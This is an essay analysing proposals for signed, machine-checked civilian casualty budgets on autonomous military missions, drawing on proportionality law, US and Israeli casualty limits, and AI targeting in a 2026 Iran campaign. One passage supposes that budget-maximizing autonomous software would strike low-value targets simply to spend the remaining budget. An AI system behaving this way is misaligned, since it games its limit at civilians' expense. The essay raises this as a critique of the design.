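# Civilian casualty budgets as machine-checked limits on autonomous military missions

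## Civilian casualty limits, damage estimates and authorization tokens

A civilian casualty budget is a limit on the total estimated civilian casualties of a military mission, and each strike uses up part of it. The idea combines two existing practices. Armed forces often estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to kill or injure, and some have set a number above which a commander must ask a superior for permission. Computer systems use signed digital messages to grant limited permissions, and other machines check those messages automatically. If such a message included a casualty budget, software could block the release of a weapon once the mission's estimated casualties reached the total a commander had set in advance. No military appears to have fielded such a system. The legal rule, the limits and the estimates are documented practice, but the budget and the system for enforcing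 it are a design whose merits are open to argument.

### The law, the cutoff and the estimate

The legal background is the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists this harm as loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts proportionality as customary law.

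The proportionality rule depends on what an attacker could expect beforehand. Deaths that nobody could have foreseen do not make a strike disproportionate, though a strike may still have been unlawful if it killed nobody only by luck. The rule sets no numerical limit, so ten expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a headquarters that is directing an offensive and plainly unlawful in an attack on one parked truck. A proportionate attack can also be unlawful. The report of an ICRC expert meeting gives two conditions for lawful incidental harm, that the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize it and that the expected harm was not excessive. If the attacker could have waited until the street emptied at nightfall without losing any military advantage, a daytime strike fails the first condition however valuable the target.

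A number is easier to delegate down a chain of command than a judgment that weighs lives against military advantage. US forces have used a number called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), or cutoff value for short, which is the casualty estimate above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. If the cutoff value is 20, a commander in the field may approve a strike with an estimate of 12 but must send one with an estimate of 25 to a superior, who may approve it. A strike can be lawful above the cutoff value or a war crime below it, because the value only determines who decides whether to approve the strike.

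The casualty estimate is a forecast, made before a planned strike, of how many civilian casualties that strike will cause. US forces produce it through collateral damage estimation (CDE), a step-by-step method for judging the risk to civilians and civilian objects based on factors such as the weapon, the surrounding buildings and how many people are probably there at that hour. The estimator, which produces the number, may be a person, a staff or a piece of software.

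### What a signed token proves

An authorization token is a signed digital message that permits stated actions within stated limits and that a machine can verify. After a user logs in to a website, for example, one server issues a token, and other servers accept it instead of asking for the password again. (These are unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process.) In a military version, the issuer, who signs the token and sets its limits, would presumably be a commander with the power to approve strikes. The token might name a mission, an area, a period of hours, the permitted kinds of target and some numerical limits.

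The signature relies on a pair of matching keys. The issuer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who needs to check the issuer's messages. Signing software uses the private key and the exact content of the message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. If it does, someone with the private key signed the message, and nobody has altered it since. If a subordinate changes a signed limit from 200 to 2,000, the test fails.

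This guarantee is strong but narrow. A valid signature does not show that the commander was well informed, that the limits are lawful, that the right person still holds the key or how much of the permission has already been used. A copy of a token passes the same test as the original, however many times either has been used, so a token that carries a budget needs a separate, trustworthy count of what has been used.

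The last part is the checker, which verifies the token and blocks any strike outside the token's limits. Its position matters more than its sophistication. It has to sit between the mission software and the weapon, so that no weapon can be released unless the check passes. If the checker could only display a warning, a strike outside the limits could still go ahead.

### A balance that each strike draws down

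Suppose a commander signs a token with a budget of 200 civilian casualties. The mission software proposes a strike, and the estimator predicts 6 civilian casualties. The charge is the amount deducted from the budget for one strike, and under the simplest rule it equals the estimate. The checker verifies the signature, confirms that the target, place and time fall within the token's terms, and compares the charge with the balance, which is the budget minus all earlier charges. This is the first strike, so the balance is 200. The checker deducts 6, leaving 194 for later strikes, and permits release. It deducts the charge before release because, if it waited for the result, several strikes could be approved against the same balance.

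Let $B_{k-1}$ be the balance before strike $k$, and $c_k$ the charge for that strike. The checker permits the strike only if $c_k \le B_{k-1}$, and then sets $B_k = B_{k-1} - c_k$. The balance therefore can never fall below zero, and the mission's total charges cannot exceed the original budget unless the issuer grants additional budget during the mission (a top-up).

A cap on each strike, unlike a budget, does not limit the total across strikes. With a cap of 20, a hundred strikes that each carry an estimate of 20 all pass, as does the next one, though the first hundred together may endanger 2,000 people. Under a budget, each strike reduces the amount left for later ones. Ten strikes with estimates of 20 use up a budget of 200, and the checker refuses the eleventh. The same budget would allow a hundred strikes if their estimates averaged 2.

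The cap is still needed alongside the budget, because a checker that enforced only the budget would allow a single strike with an estimate of 180 civilian casualties on the first morning. A token should probably include both limits, though neither would replace the proportionality judgment required for each attack.

### Maven and the 2026 campaign in Iran

A cap on civilian casualties per strike limits the total only if something also limits the number of strikes. For a long time, the labor of finding and preparing targets did much to limit that number, but software is now removing the need for that labor.

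The clearest case is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that Palantir supplies to the US military. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform combines drone video, satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. In the same interface, a user can select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, order the strike and watch the effect. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 staff to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

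Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on March 9, 2026 that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), which describes the memo in detail, and the Reuters report published in The Business Standard as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* both give the deadline as the end of the fiscal year in September, although some accounts treat the change as complete in March. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the platform was in every US combatant command in March. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven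 Smart System*.

Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. The figure of 13,500 US strikes comes from Cooper (2026), *Statement for the Record*, which reported "over 13,500 strikes" in 38 days of major combat to the Senate Armed Services Committee on May 14. Admiral Cooper heads Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) had earlier given a count of over 13,000 targets. The two documents use "strike" and "target" almost interchangeably (more than 450 ballistic missile "targets" in one are more than 450 "strikes" in the other), but a budget would need a definition of one strike before any could be counted against it. Both totals stop at the April ceasefire, and US forces were bombing Iran again by July, as CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New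 Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026) records.

It is less certain how many of those strikes involved Maven. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that almost all of the 13,500 did, but the Reuters story he links to is from March 20, only three weeks into the campaign, so it cannot be the source for a 38-day total. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the operation "leveraged" Maven for strikes "across the entire battle space" and put the total at 13,000 targets, but did not give the share that involved Maven (Breaking Defense, *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that over 13,000 strikes had AI assistance. Very wide use is therefore well supported, but what the software contributed to any particular strike remains mostly secret.

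Cooper's total averages about 355 strikes a day, or one every four minutes. In the first 24 hours, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, an average of more than one every minute and a half. Park, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, found that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, partly because crews needed rest and partly because planners had probably worked through their original list and had to identify and validate new targets. At 355 strikes a day, a cap of 20 per strike would allow estimated civilian casualties to total 7,100 a day. Nothing suggests that the real estimates came anywhere near that total, but the cap would not have prevented them from reaching it.

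Staff can spend more than four minutes assessing each target even when strikes come four minutes apart, because many people work in parallel and fixed targets can be vetted long before a war starts. Defense One (2026) describes a process in which an intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Pentagon policy still requires that humans select every target. Targets that turn up during the fighting are harder to vet. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that forces engaged them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is more than a hundred targets a day that nobody could have fully checked in advance.

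Observers disagree about how well human review held up. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of analytical rigor. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council of six conflicts including Iran, concludes that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than human review can validate them. None of them gives a measured review time per target, so both sides rely on informed judgment, but the arithmetic and the staffing support the more pessimistic view. Cooper confirmed to senators that Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team had gone from ten people to one (Miami Herald, 2026).

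A civilian casualty budget is appealing because people who cannot examine hundreds of strikes a day might still be able to set one total carefully and have a machine enforce it. The appeal is greater on an autonomous mission, where software would choose and release strikes within limits that people had set in advance, and no person would review individual strikes. By the Pentagon's description, Maven does not work that way. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that viewers of a public demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

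A casualty budget may not stop a strike if the casualty estimate assumes the wrong kind of target. In the worst known strike of the campaign, on its first day, US forces hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's account; other counts exceed 175. Preliminary findings leaked to the press indicate that officers used outdated intelligence and thought they were striking a military base. If so, any casualty estimate would have been for a base and presumably low, so a checker would have approved the strike and deducted little from the budget.

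Hudson's own proposal responds to civilian harm after it has happened. Software engineers set an "error budget" for a service, and if it fails more often than the budget allows, they stop new releases until someone has found and fixed the cause. Hudson wants Congress to adopt a similar "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the targeting system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. The rule would have applied to Minab, but only after the children were dead and the evidence had reached someone with the authority to act on it.

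## How militaries have set casualty limits per strike and per day

Unlike Hudson's stop rule, the cutoff value applied before a strike, when a commander could still call it off. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff in 2018, almost eight years before the Iran campaign. Its use and a short-lived Israeli limit on the number of civilians at risk each day are the closest thing to a field trial of a casualty budget.

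### Mullah Omar and the first numbers

On October 7, 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed CIA Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, an Air Force officer who ran the Predator operations cell at the time, later told Defense Daily that four people stood around Omar. His team had watched Omar for three days and believed the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa replied that nobody could prove they weren't civilians, and told the general in charge not to shoot. Omar drove away and the drone lost his car. US forces searched for him for years, and Afghan officials later said he had died of tuberculosis in 2013.

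Until then, by Gersten's account, nobody had discussed a numerical limit. Commanders judged proportionality case by case, and sometimes a tank crew or a fighter pilot had to make the judgment. The drone changed that by sending live pictures to people far from the fighting, who had time to argue about what they saw. Several months after Omar's escape, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A commander who had a value of 6 and counted four bystanders could then go ahead, and the lawyers would have to drop their objections.

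This is one participant's recollection from some twenty years later. Gersten plainly resented the lawyers, and the conference may have had other motives. Still, in his account the number was there to let commanders shoot, which suggests that a casualty limit doesn't have to begin as a restraint.

The effort led to a limit of 30 civilian casualties for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the term "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" was in use by 2011. There was never a single American number. Gersten recalls a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* found that special operations forces and the wider coalition could work under different values in the same country, and Military Times described a sliding scale that depended on the target and its location. The Pentagon usually classified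 the values, so the public record consists of leaks and interviews:

| War and period | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, surge from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times, BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, early campaign against ISIS | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
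| Iraq and Syria, 2016 | 5, or up to 10 in some areas | BuzzFeed News, Military Times |

The two figures for Afghanistan may both be right, since a value could change with the target and the month.

### Who approves, and what the number came to mean

A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that these values were "a way of deciding who can approve the attack". If a strike's expected civilian casualties exceeded the value, the strike was not prohibited, but the decision moved up to the head of the air operations center, the regional commander, the defense secretary or even the president. Gersten recalls that superiors granted every request he made.

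People could treat the value as permission for any strike with a lower estimate, which its designers had not intended. A US intelligence official once asked a special operations drone team how they decided that too many civilians were present. "As long as it's under 10," a soldier answered, "we're good to take the shot." This is legally wrong, because a strike with an estimate of 9 can still be unlawful. But the mistake is natural. When a number is used to decide who may approve a strike, people tend to assume that it also determines whether the strike is acceptable. A checker could reinforce that assumption, because its approval would be the last step before the weapon's release and would look like a judgment that the strike was acceptable.

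In May 2013 Obama announced that no lethal strike against a terrorist would go ahead without "near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". Strikes in Pakistan and Yemen fell steeply after this standard came in, although other things may have contributed. Dilanian (2014), in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*, reported that the White House did not apply the standard to the new bombing campaign against ISIS because it considered Iraq and Syria, unlike Yemen and Somalia, areas of "active hostilities". In Iraq and Syria, a cutoff value of zero sent a risky strike to a higher headquarters, which could approve it. People often confuse that cutoff with the 2013 standard, which prohibited strikes that did not meet it.

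### Zero against ISIS, and the loosening

A casualty limit of zero still affected which targets commanders struck. Soon after the bombing spread to Syria in September 2014, commanders had identified seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as headquarters. A retired officer told Military Times that commanders did not bomb them because civilians were too close.

A Pentagon report on a March 2015 strike on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, gives the value as "NCV = 0". The strike probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News describes it as a violation of the threshold, but a cutoff value applies to the estimate that staff make before a strike. If they estimated zero deaths and four people died, the estimate was wrong, but staff may still have followed the limit.

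The Pentagon loosened its limits in stages. In the fall of 2015, it began letting Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war, approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's approval. Six defense officials told Military Times that by April 2016, strikes in several areas were allowed to cause up to 10 civilian casualties. Such an area might be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours. Defense Daily reports that the rules of engagement were relaxed at the end of 2016, so the Pentagon probably loosened them again after the spring.

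These temporary zones specified a place, a period, a kind of target and a casualty limit, which is the closest US practice came to the terms of an authorization token. They had no running total, so two strikes on the same block could each have an estimate of 10 civilian casualties.

### The removal in 2018 and the argument over it

The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine with little public notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, an instruction issued in December 2015, set out the rules for estimating collateral damage. A later classified version, 3160.01C, kept the method but eliminated the values. "We did not find them to be either effective or useful," Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense Daily. Howard gave no figures to support this, and it's hard to see how the Pentagon could have produced any, since he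 also said that isolating the effect of any one tool on civilian casualties was generally impractical.

Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later advised the Dutch civilian-protection organization PAX, gave a better reason. Forces compare a limit with an estimate of civilian deaths, and in more than twenty years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon check its estimates against the deaths that followed. A limit serves little purpose if nobody can trust the estimate. He pointed out that errors could lead forces to hold back unnecessarily or to use too much force. Garlasco preferred civilian harm mitigation, the cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and amends that had developed in place of cutoff values.

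Two other critics of the Pentagon thought the removal was a mistake. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, valued the number as a "forcing mechanism" because setting it required somebody to discuss, before a campaign, how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Without a number, that discussion might never happen. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that people who order air strikes from a distance need some check that makes them think about civilians, because unlike soldiers on the ground, they do not deal with the people who live there. He also said there was "strong evidence" that lower values meant fewer civilian casualties. That may well be so, but commanders who set a value of 1 are likely to be cautious in other ways too, so it would be difficult to separate the effect of the number from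 the effect of their caution.

Neither Woods nor Garlasco believed that the Pentagon knew how accurate its estimates were. Woods saw bad estimates as a reason to keep a check in place. He said that he might be more relaxed about losing the cutoff value if the estimates were properly calibrated and commanders learned from their errors.

Woods seems right on this point. In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the threshold that sent high casualty estimates to a superior, but commanders kept weighing the same doubtful estimates, with one less occasion for a second opinion. Garlasco's objection has more force against a casualty budget, because it adds many estimates together and lets software act on the total. Holewinski's defense only partly applies to an autonomous mission. The discussion she wanted could take place when the issuer sets the budget, but a checker that approves each strike in a fraction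 of a second would not prompt anyone to have it again.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who directed the air operations center in 2001, criticized a limit of zero as stricter than international law requires. He argued that the restriction gives a group like ISIS time to commit atrocities, so a rule meant to protect civilians may lead to more civilian deaths. A former senior official objected to announcing such a policy, telling BuzzFeed News that once fighters know a civilian's presence will stop a strike, they will make sure to travel with a woman in the front seat and a child in the back.

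Deptula's argument is sound in principle, and the seven buildings in Raqqa are the kind of case he had in mind. It is less clear how much the zero value slowed the war. The coalition had dropped more than 40,000 bombs by April 2016, including 3,227 in November 2015. Zero was the value for most targets during much of that time, but a superior could waive it. Deptula's objection would apply more strongly to a hard limit in software than to the old cutoff value, because the checker would block the strike unless the issuer granted a top-up.

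### US rules in 2026

No public US rule in 2026 sets a number of civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval, or requires anyone to set one. Although the public cutoff is gone, the US military still teaches casualty estimation. An August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the 3160.01 series of instructions and a casualty estimation worksheet among the materials for students of collateral damage estimation. Some commanders may still work under a numerical limit, since rules of engagement for particular operations are usually secret.

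The main policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that took effect that December. Before its release, officials and advocates discussed whether the department would bring back cutoff values or adopt a measure without numbers. The cutoff values do not appear to have returned. The instruction remains in force, at least on paper, and a June memo from the Department of War (2026), as the department is now also called, lists it as a reference.

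It is doubtful that the Pentagon follows the instruction. Federal law requires it to have a civilian casualty policy and to comply with it, but the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) concluded in May that it may not be complying. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the department had fully implemented none of the 11 objectives in the 2022 action plan behind the policy. The Army had also stopped funding a database that would have recorded civilian harm in a standard form, which is needed to test casualty estimates against results. The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's call for a compliance plan. He said that a review of the policy would finish by the end of 2026 and that the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

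Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a gathering of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the administration had lowered the level at which officers can authorize lethal force and had broadened the categories of target. A cutoff value has the opposite effect on authorization because it sends the riskiest decisions to higher levels of command.

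According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Hegseth polled the major commands in early 2025 on options for the program that ranged from a 65 percent staff cut to abolition. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two asked to keep the whole program. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" a year before the strike on the school in Minab. Hegseth gutted the program anyway. In April 2026 the under secretary proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and the commanders backed the idea.

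Software has taken over some of the assessment work. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased report from the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The center developed an AI assistant that analyzes data on the civilian environment, and in an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 percent. The Intercept gives no comparable figure for accuracy. The US military would therefore be adopting a casualty budget at a time when it can produce assessments faster, has fewer people to question them, and has given up the numerical limit the budget would depend on.

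### Israel's levels and the order of October 7

The New York Times published the fullest account of another military's limits, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, on December 26, 2024. It draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose or vet targets. The Times found that the Israeli military sorted strikes into four levels of risk. The lowest allowed no danger to civilians, and the others allowed up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. An order issued on October 7, 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack that killed 1,200 people, made 20 the standard limit.

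The Israeli limit of 20 is lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, but a fair comparison depends on which targets each limit covered. Gersten associated the value of 30 with Osama bin Laden and zero with low-level commanders. The Israeli order gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk 20 civilians in strikes on a wide range of targets, including ordinary fighters. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* explains that the military could bomb a rank-and-file militant at home, surrounded by relatives and neighbors, where previously it would have waited until he was alone outside. The military accepted greater risk to civilians for more valuable targets, and on a few occasions senior commanders approved strikes that they knew would endanger about 100 civilians or more.

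Some strikes reached the order's limit. One killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, citing the Times investigation. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, a figure the Times used to show the effect of the change. These counts are of actual deaths, while the order applied to expected deaths, which the military often estimated with a crude model based on cellphone use. From November 2023 the military tightened its rules and halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk for low-level targets, though the rules stayed far looser than before the war.

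### Five hundred civilians a day

On October 8, 2023, the day after it raised the limit for each strike, the Israeli military issued an order that allowed attacks in Gaza to "cumulatively endanger up to 500 civilians each day", in the Times's words, as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive US news site. No closer precedent for a casualty budget is publicly known. The order set a daily total in advance, and each strike had to count against it by the number of civilians put at risk.

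Military officials told the Times that the order was a precaution meant to cap the number of daily strikes. It would have limited strikes only indirectly, because the daily allowance would cover 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians or 250 that each endangered 2. At about 355 strikes a day, the pace of the later US campaign in Iran, staying within the allowance would have required an average of fewer than 1.5 civilians endangered per strike.

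The limit lasted two days. According to the Times, the order of October 8 set the limit at 500, and the military lifted it on October 10. Officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed to be lawful. Reuters also reports that the military removed a cumulative daily limit, but Common Dreams describes the October 8 order as the removal of an earlier limit. There seems to be no public record of who kept the tally or whether it ever reached 500. The episode therefore can't show whether a cumulative limit works, but it shows how easily a military can discard one that exists only as an order. A signed token would make the limit harder for subordinates to change, though the issuer could still sign a new token without a limit.

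The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7. It said that its means and methods had been lawful throughout, and noted that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. Its claim of lawfulness is compatible with everything the Times reported about the numbers.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers could have interpreted the limit of 500 endangered civilians a day as a quota that they had to reach. An officer who learns that headquarters has accepted that number may conclude that headquarters expects a matching pace of bombing, and that endangering only 80 civilians in a day will look like a lack of effort.

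The daily reset adds to the pressure, because officers lose whatever they have not used by midnight. It also lets the permitted total grow with the length of the war, to 15,000 after thirty days. A budget for a whole mission does not grow with time, and it reduces the pressure because whatever is left on Monday can still be used on Tuesday. Some pressure would return if the token neared its expiry with a large balance left.

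With autonomous software the quota reading could become literal. Suppose that the software chooses targets so as to maximize

$$\sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if it strikes target $i$ and 0 if it does not, $v_i$ is the military value of the target, $c_i$ is the casualty estimate and $B$ is the budget. Casualties within the budget cost nothing in this formula. As long as targets of any positive value remain, the software will go on striking them until the balance can't cover another, and it will do this without any wish to harm civilians. A parked truck with a value of 3 and an estimate of 2 is worth hitting simply because there are 2 left to spend.

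To fix this, the software could subtract a penalty for expected casualties from the value of each strike, maximizing $\sum_i (v_i - \lambda c_i)x_i$ under the same limit. Here $\lambda$ is the military value that the software must gain for each expected casualty. If $\lambda$ is 2, the truck scores $3 - 4 = -1$, and the software does not strike it, however much of the casualty budget remains. But someone must choose $\lambda$, and so decide how much military advantage justifies each expected civilian casualty. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties and a command post five.

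## What a casualty limit leaves out of the proportionality judgment

No table converts tanks into civilian lives, and this is a problem for every casualty limit, not only for software that needs a value for $\lambda$. The proportionality rule weighs the harm from an attack against the advantage of that same attack, but a casualty limit covers only the harm. Suppose that ten expected deaths are acceptable in the attack on the headquarters and that six are excessive in the attack on the parked truck. Any limit low enough to stop the attack on the truck would also stop the attack on the headquarters. This is true of a cutoff value, a cap on each strike and the balance of a budget, so choosing the number more carefully cannot solve the problem.

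The US procedure dealt with this by using the casualty estimate twice. A group of authors with military experience explain in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, that the estimate first helped determine whether a strike would be disproportionate, in which case nobody could approve it. A person had to weigh the military advantage at this step. The estimate was compared with the cutoff value only if the strike passed this test. A checker that enforces a casualty budget automates something like the second step but does not perform the first.

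The same paper describes the first step as highly subjective because it compares "dissimilar values" that are hard to measure. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, reaches a similar view on the related question of how much doubt a commander may accept about whether a target is military. The Pentagon's manual tells commanders to consider the risk to civilians and the military advantage, among other things, but Voss writes that "in practice, numbers cannot be associated with the values" and that commanders rely on intuition and experience.

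Experts can disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to civilian harm and military advantage, though it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many clear cases. Daniel Statman and colleagues later asked military officers and academic experts how many civilian deaths they would accept for the same objective, and reported wide variation in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). A uniform casualty limit would make commanders consistent about the harm, but they would still disagree as much about what the target is worth.

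A casualty count is also an incomplete measure of the harm. The legal rule covers damage to civilian objects, so destroying an apartment block while its residents are away counts as harm, although the casualty estimate may be zero. A count also gives every civilian the same weight, which the Pentagon's reading of the law may not. Voss points to a passage in the manual about civilians whom the enemy employs in or on military objectives. It allows a commander to consider the enemy's responsibility for their presence when judging whether the harm is excessive. Counting every civilian equally differs from the manual's rule, though many people would prefer it on moral grounds.

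### A strike within budget and a strike beyond it

In the mission with a budget of 200, a cap of 20 per strike and a balance of 194, the software finds an enemy supply truck broken down beside a bakery. The truck is a lawful target, but it is carrying spare tires that nobody is waiting for. The estimate is six civilian deaths, which is below both the cap and the balance. The strike also meets the token's other terms, so the checker permits release. But six expected deaths are plainly excessive for a load of tires, so the strike is unlawful, even though every component worked as designed and the estimate may have been accurate.

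Three weeks later the balance is 3. The software finds a mobile missile launcher whose crew is preparing to fire at a city. The estimate is 5 civilian casualties, no alternative weapon would reduce it, and there is no time to wait. Most military lawyers would probably consider this attack proportionate, but the checker rejects it because the estimate exceeds the balance. On the first morning, the checker would have approved the same attack, with the same expected harm and advantage. Earlier strikes on other targets have since reduced the balance, but under the proportionality rule their casualties have no bearing on whether this attack is excessive.

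Hitting the truck is legally the more serious of the two errors. The attacker commits a violation and may commit a war crime, whereas the proportionality rule never obliges anyone to attack. The refusal may still lead to deaths in the city.

Adding up strikes has some legal basis when they form one attack. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified Additional Protocol I that they would assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If twelve strikes in one night are meant to disable one air defense network, it makes sense to compare their total harm with the value of disabling the network. A budget for that night would at least add up the harm that belongs in that comparison. But a month of strikes on whatever targets turn up is not one attack on any ordinary reading.

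A casualty budget for a month of strikes limits the total number of civilian deaths, which the proportionality rule does not. A thousand strikes may each be proportionate and together kill several thousand civilians. People who find that troubling have a good moral or political reason to want a budget, but a commander who stays within it can't cite that as evidence that any one strike was lawful.

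### A policy ceiling or a limit for each class of target

Supporters of a budget can accept all this and describe the budget as policy, since rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. Just Security gives the example of restricted target lists, which may allow an attack on a lawful target only at night or only with a particular weapon, even where this reduces the military advantage. On this view, a strike must pass the legal test and also fit within the budget, and the issuer chose to accept the risk that the system would refuse a strike like the one on the launcher.

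This answer is sound but limited, because the budget does not determine whether an attack is proportionate. Someone still has to compare civilian harm with military advantage for each attack. In a conventional operation a commander does this with a lawyer's advice, but on an autonomous mission nobody is there to do it. The issuer could make the judgment in advance for a list of known targets, but not for a truck that nobody has yet seen.

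Deptula's objection that strict limits can lead to civilian deaths also applies to a budget that serves as policy. Neugroschel, a US Navy lawyer, makes a similar case at greater length in the thesis *The Danger of a Perfect Strike* (2019).

Her opening example gives the argument limited support. In 2016 the United States carried out more than 495 air strikes to help Libyan forces retake the city of Sirte from ISIS. The operation took months instead of the weeks planners had expected, which she attributes to urban fighting and human shields. Yet she counts it as a success with few civilian deaths, an estimated 11 to 75, so it is at least as good an example of restraint working. She also warns that repeated restraint could become a new, stricter rule of customary law. That seems less likely, because a practice becomes customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires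 it, and a government can state that its budget is policy rather than a legal obligation.

The other remedy is to set a separate limit for each class of target. A token might allow up to 15 estimated civilian casualties for a headquarters, 3 for a tank and 0 for a truck. The checker would then refuse the strike beside the bakery. The American cutoff values that varied with the target followed the same principle. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher's *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) similarly suggested that commanders could program autonomous weapons with conservative ceilings on collateral damage for particular kinds of target and adjust them as the battle changed.

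Class limits bring military advantage into the software, but they require someone to put a number on it. They also give every target in a class the same limit. A truck carrying spare tires gets the same limit as a truck carrying the only fuel for a tank column that attacks at dawn. A headquarters keeps its limit even if the staff moved out last night and it has lost most of its value. The law requires a judgment about the advantage of this attack in the circumstances of the moment, while the issuer wrote the limits days earlier for a typical case. The best argument for class limits is that, if they are low enough, they will mostly err toward refusing an attack. But any limit above zero is too high for an abandoned headquarters.

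The issuer therefore judges military advantage in general when setting the limits, and whoever later assigns a target to a class judges it for that specific target. On an autonomous mission, software assigns the class. If it misclassified a family's truck as a mobile command post, the permitted casualties would rise from 0 to 15.

### The ethical governor

Years before Maven existed, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a version of this idea, which they described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. Their governor was a software component between the part of a robot that proposes a lethal action and the part that carries it out, which is where a checker would have to be.

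The governor starts with a proposed attack and evidence about it, consisting of sensor data on the target, the target's location and surroundings, and the mission orders. It converts this evidence into statements that a program can test, such as "the target is inside an authorized zone."

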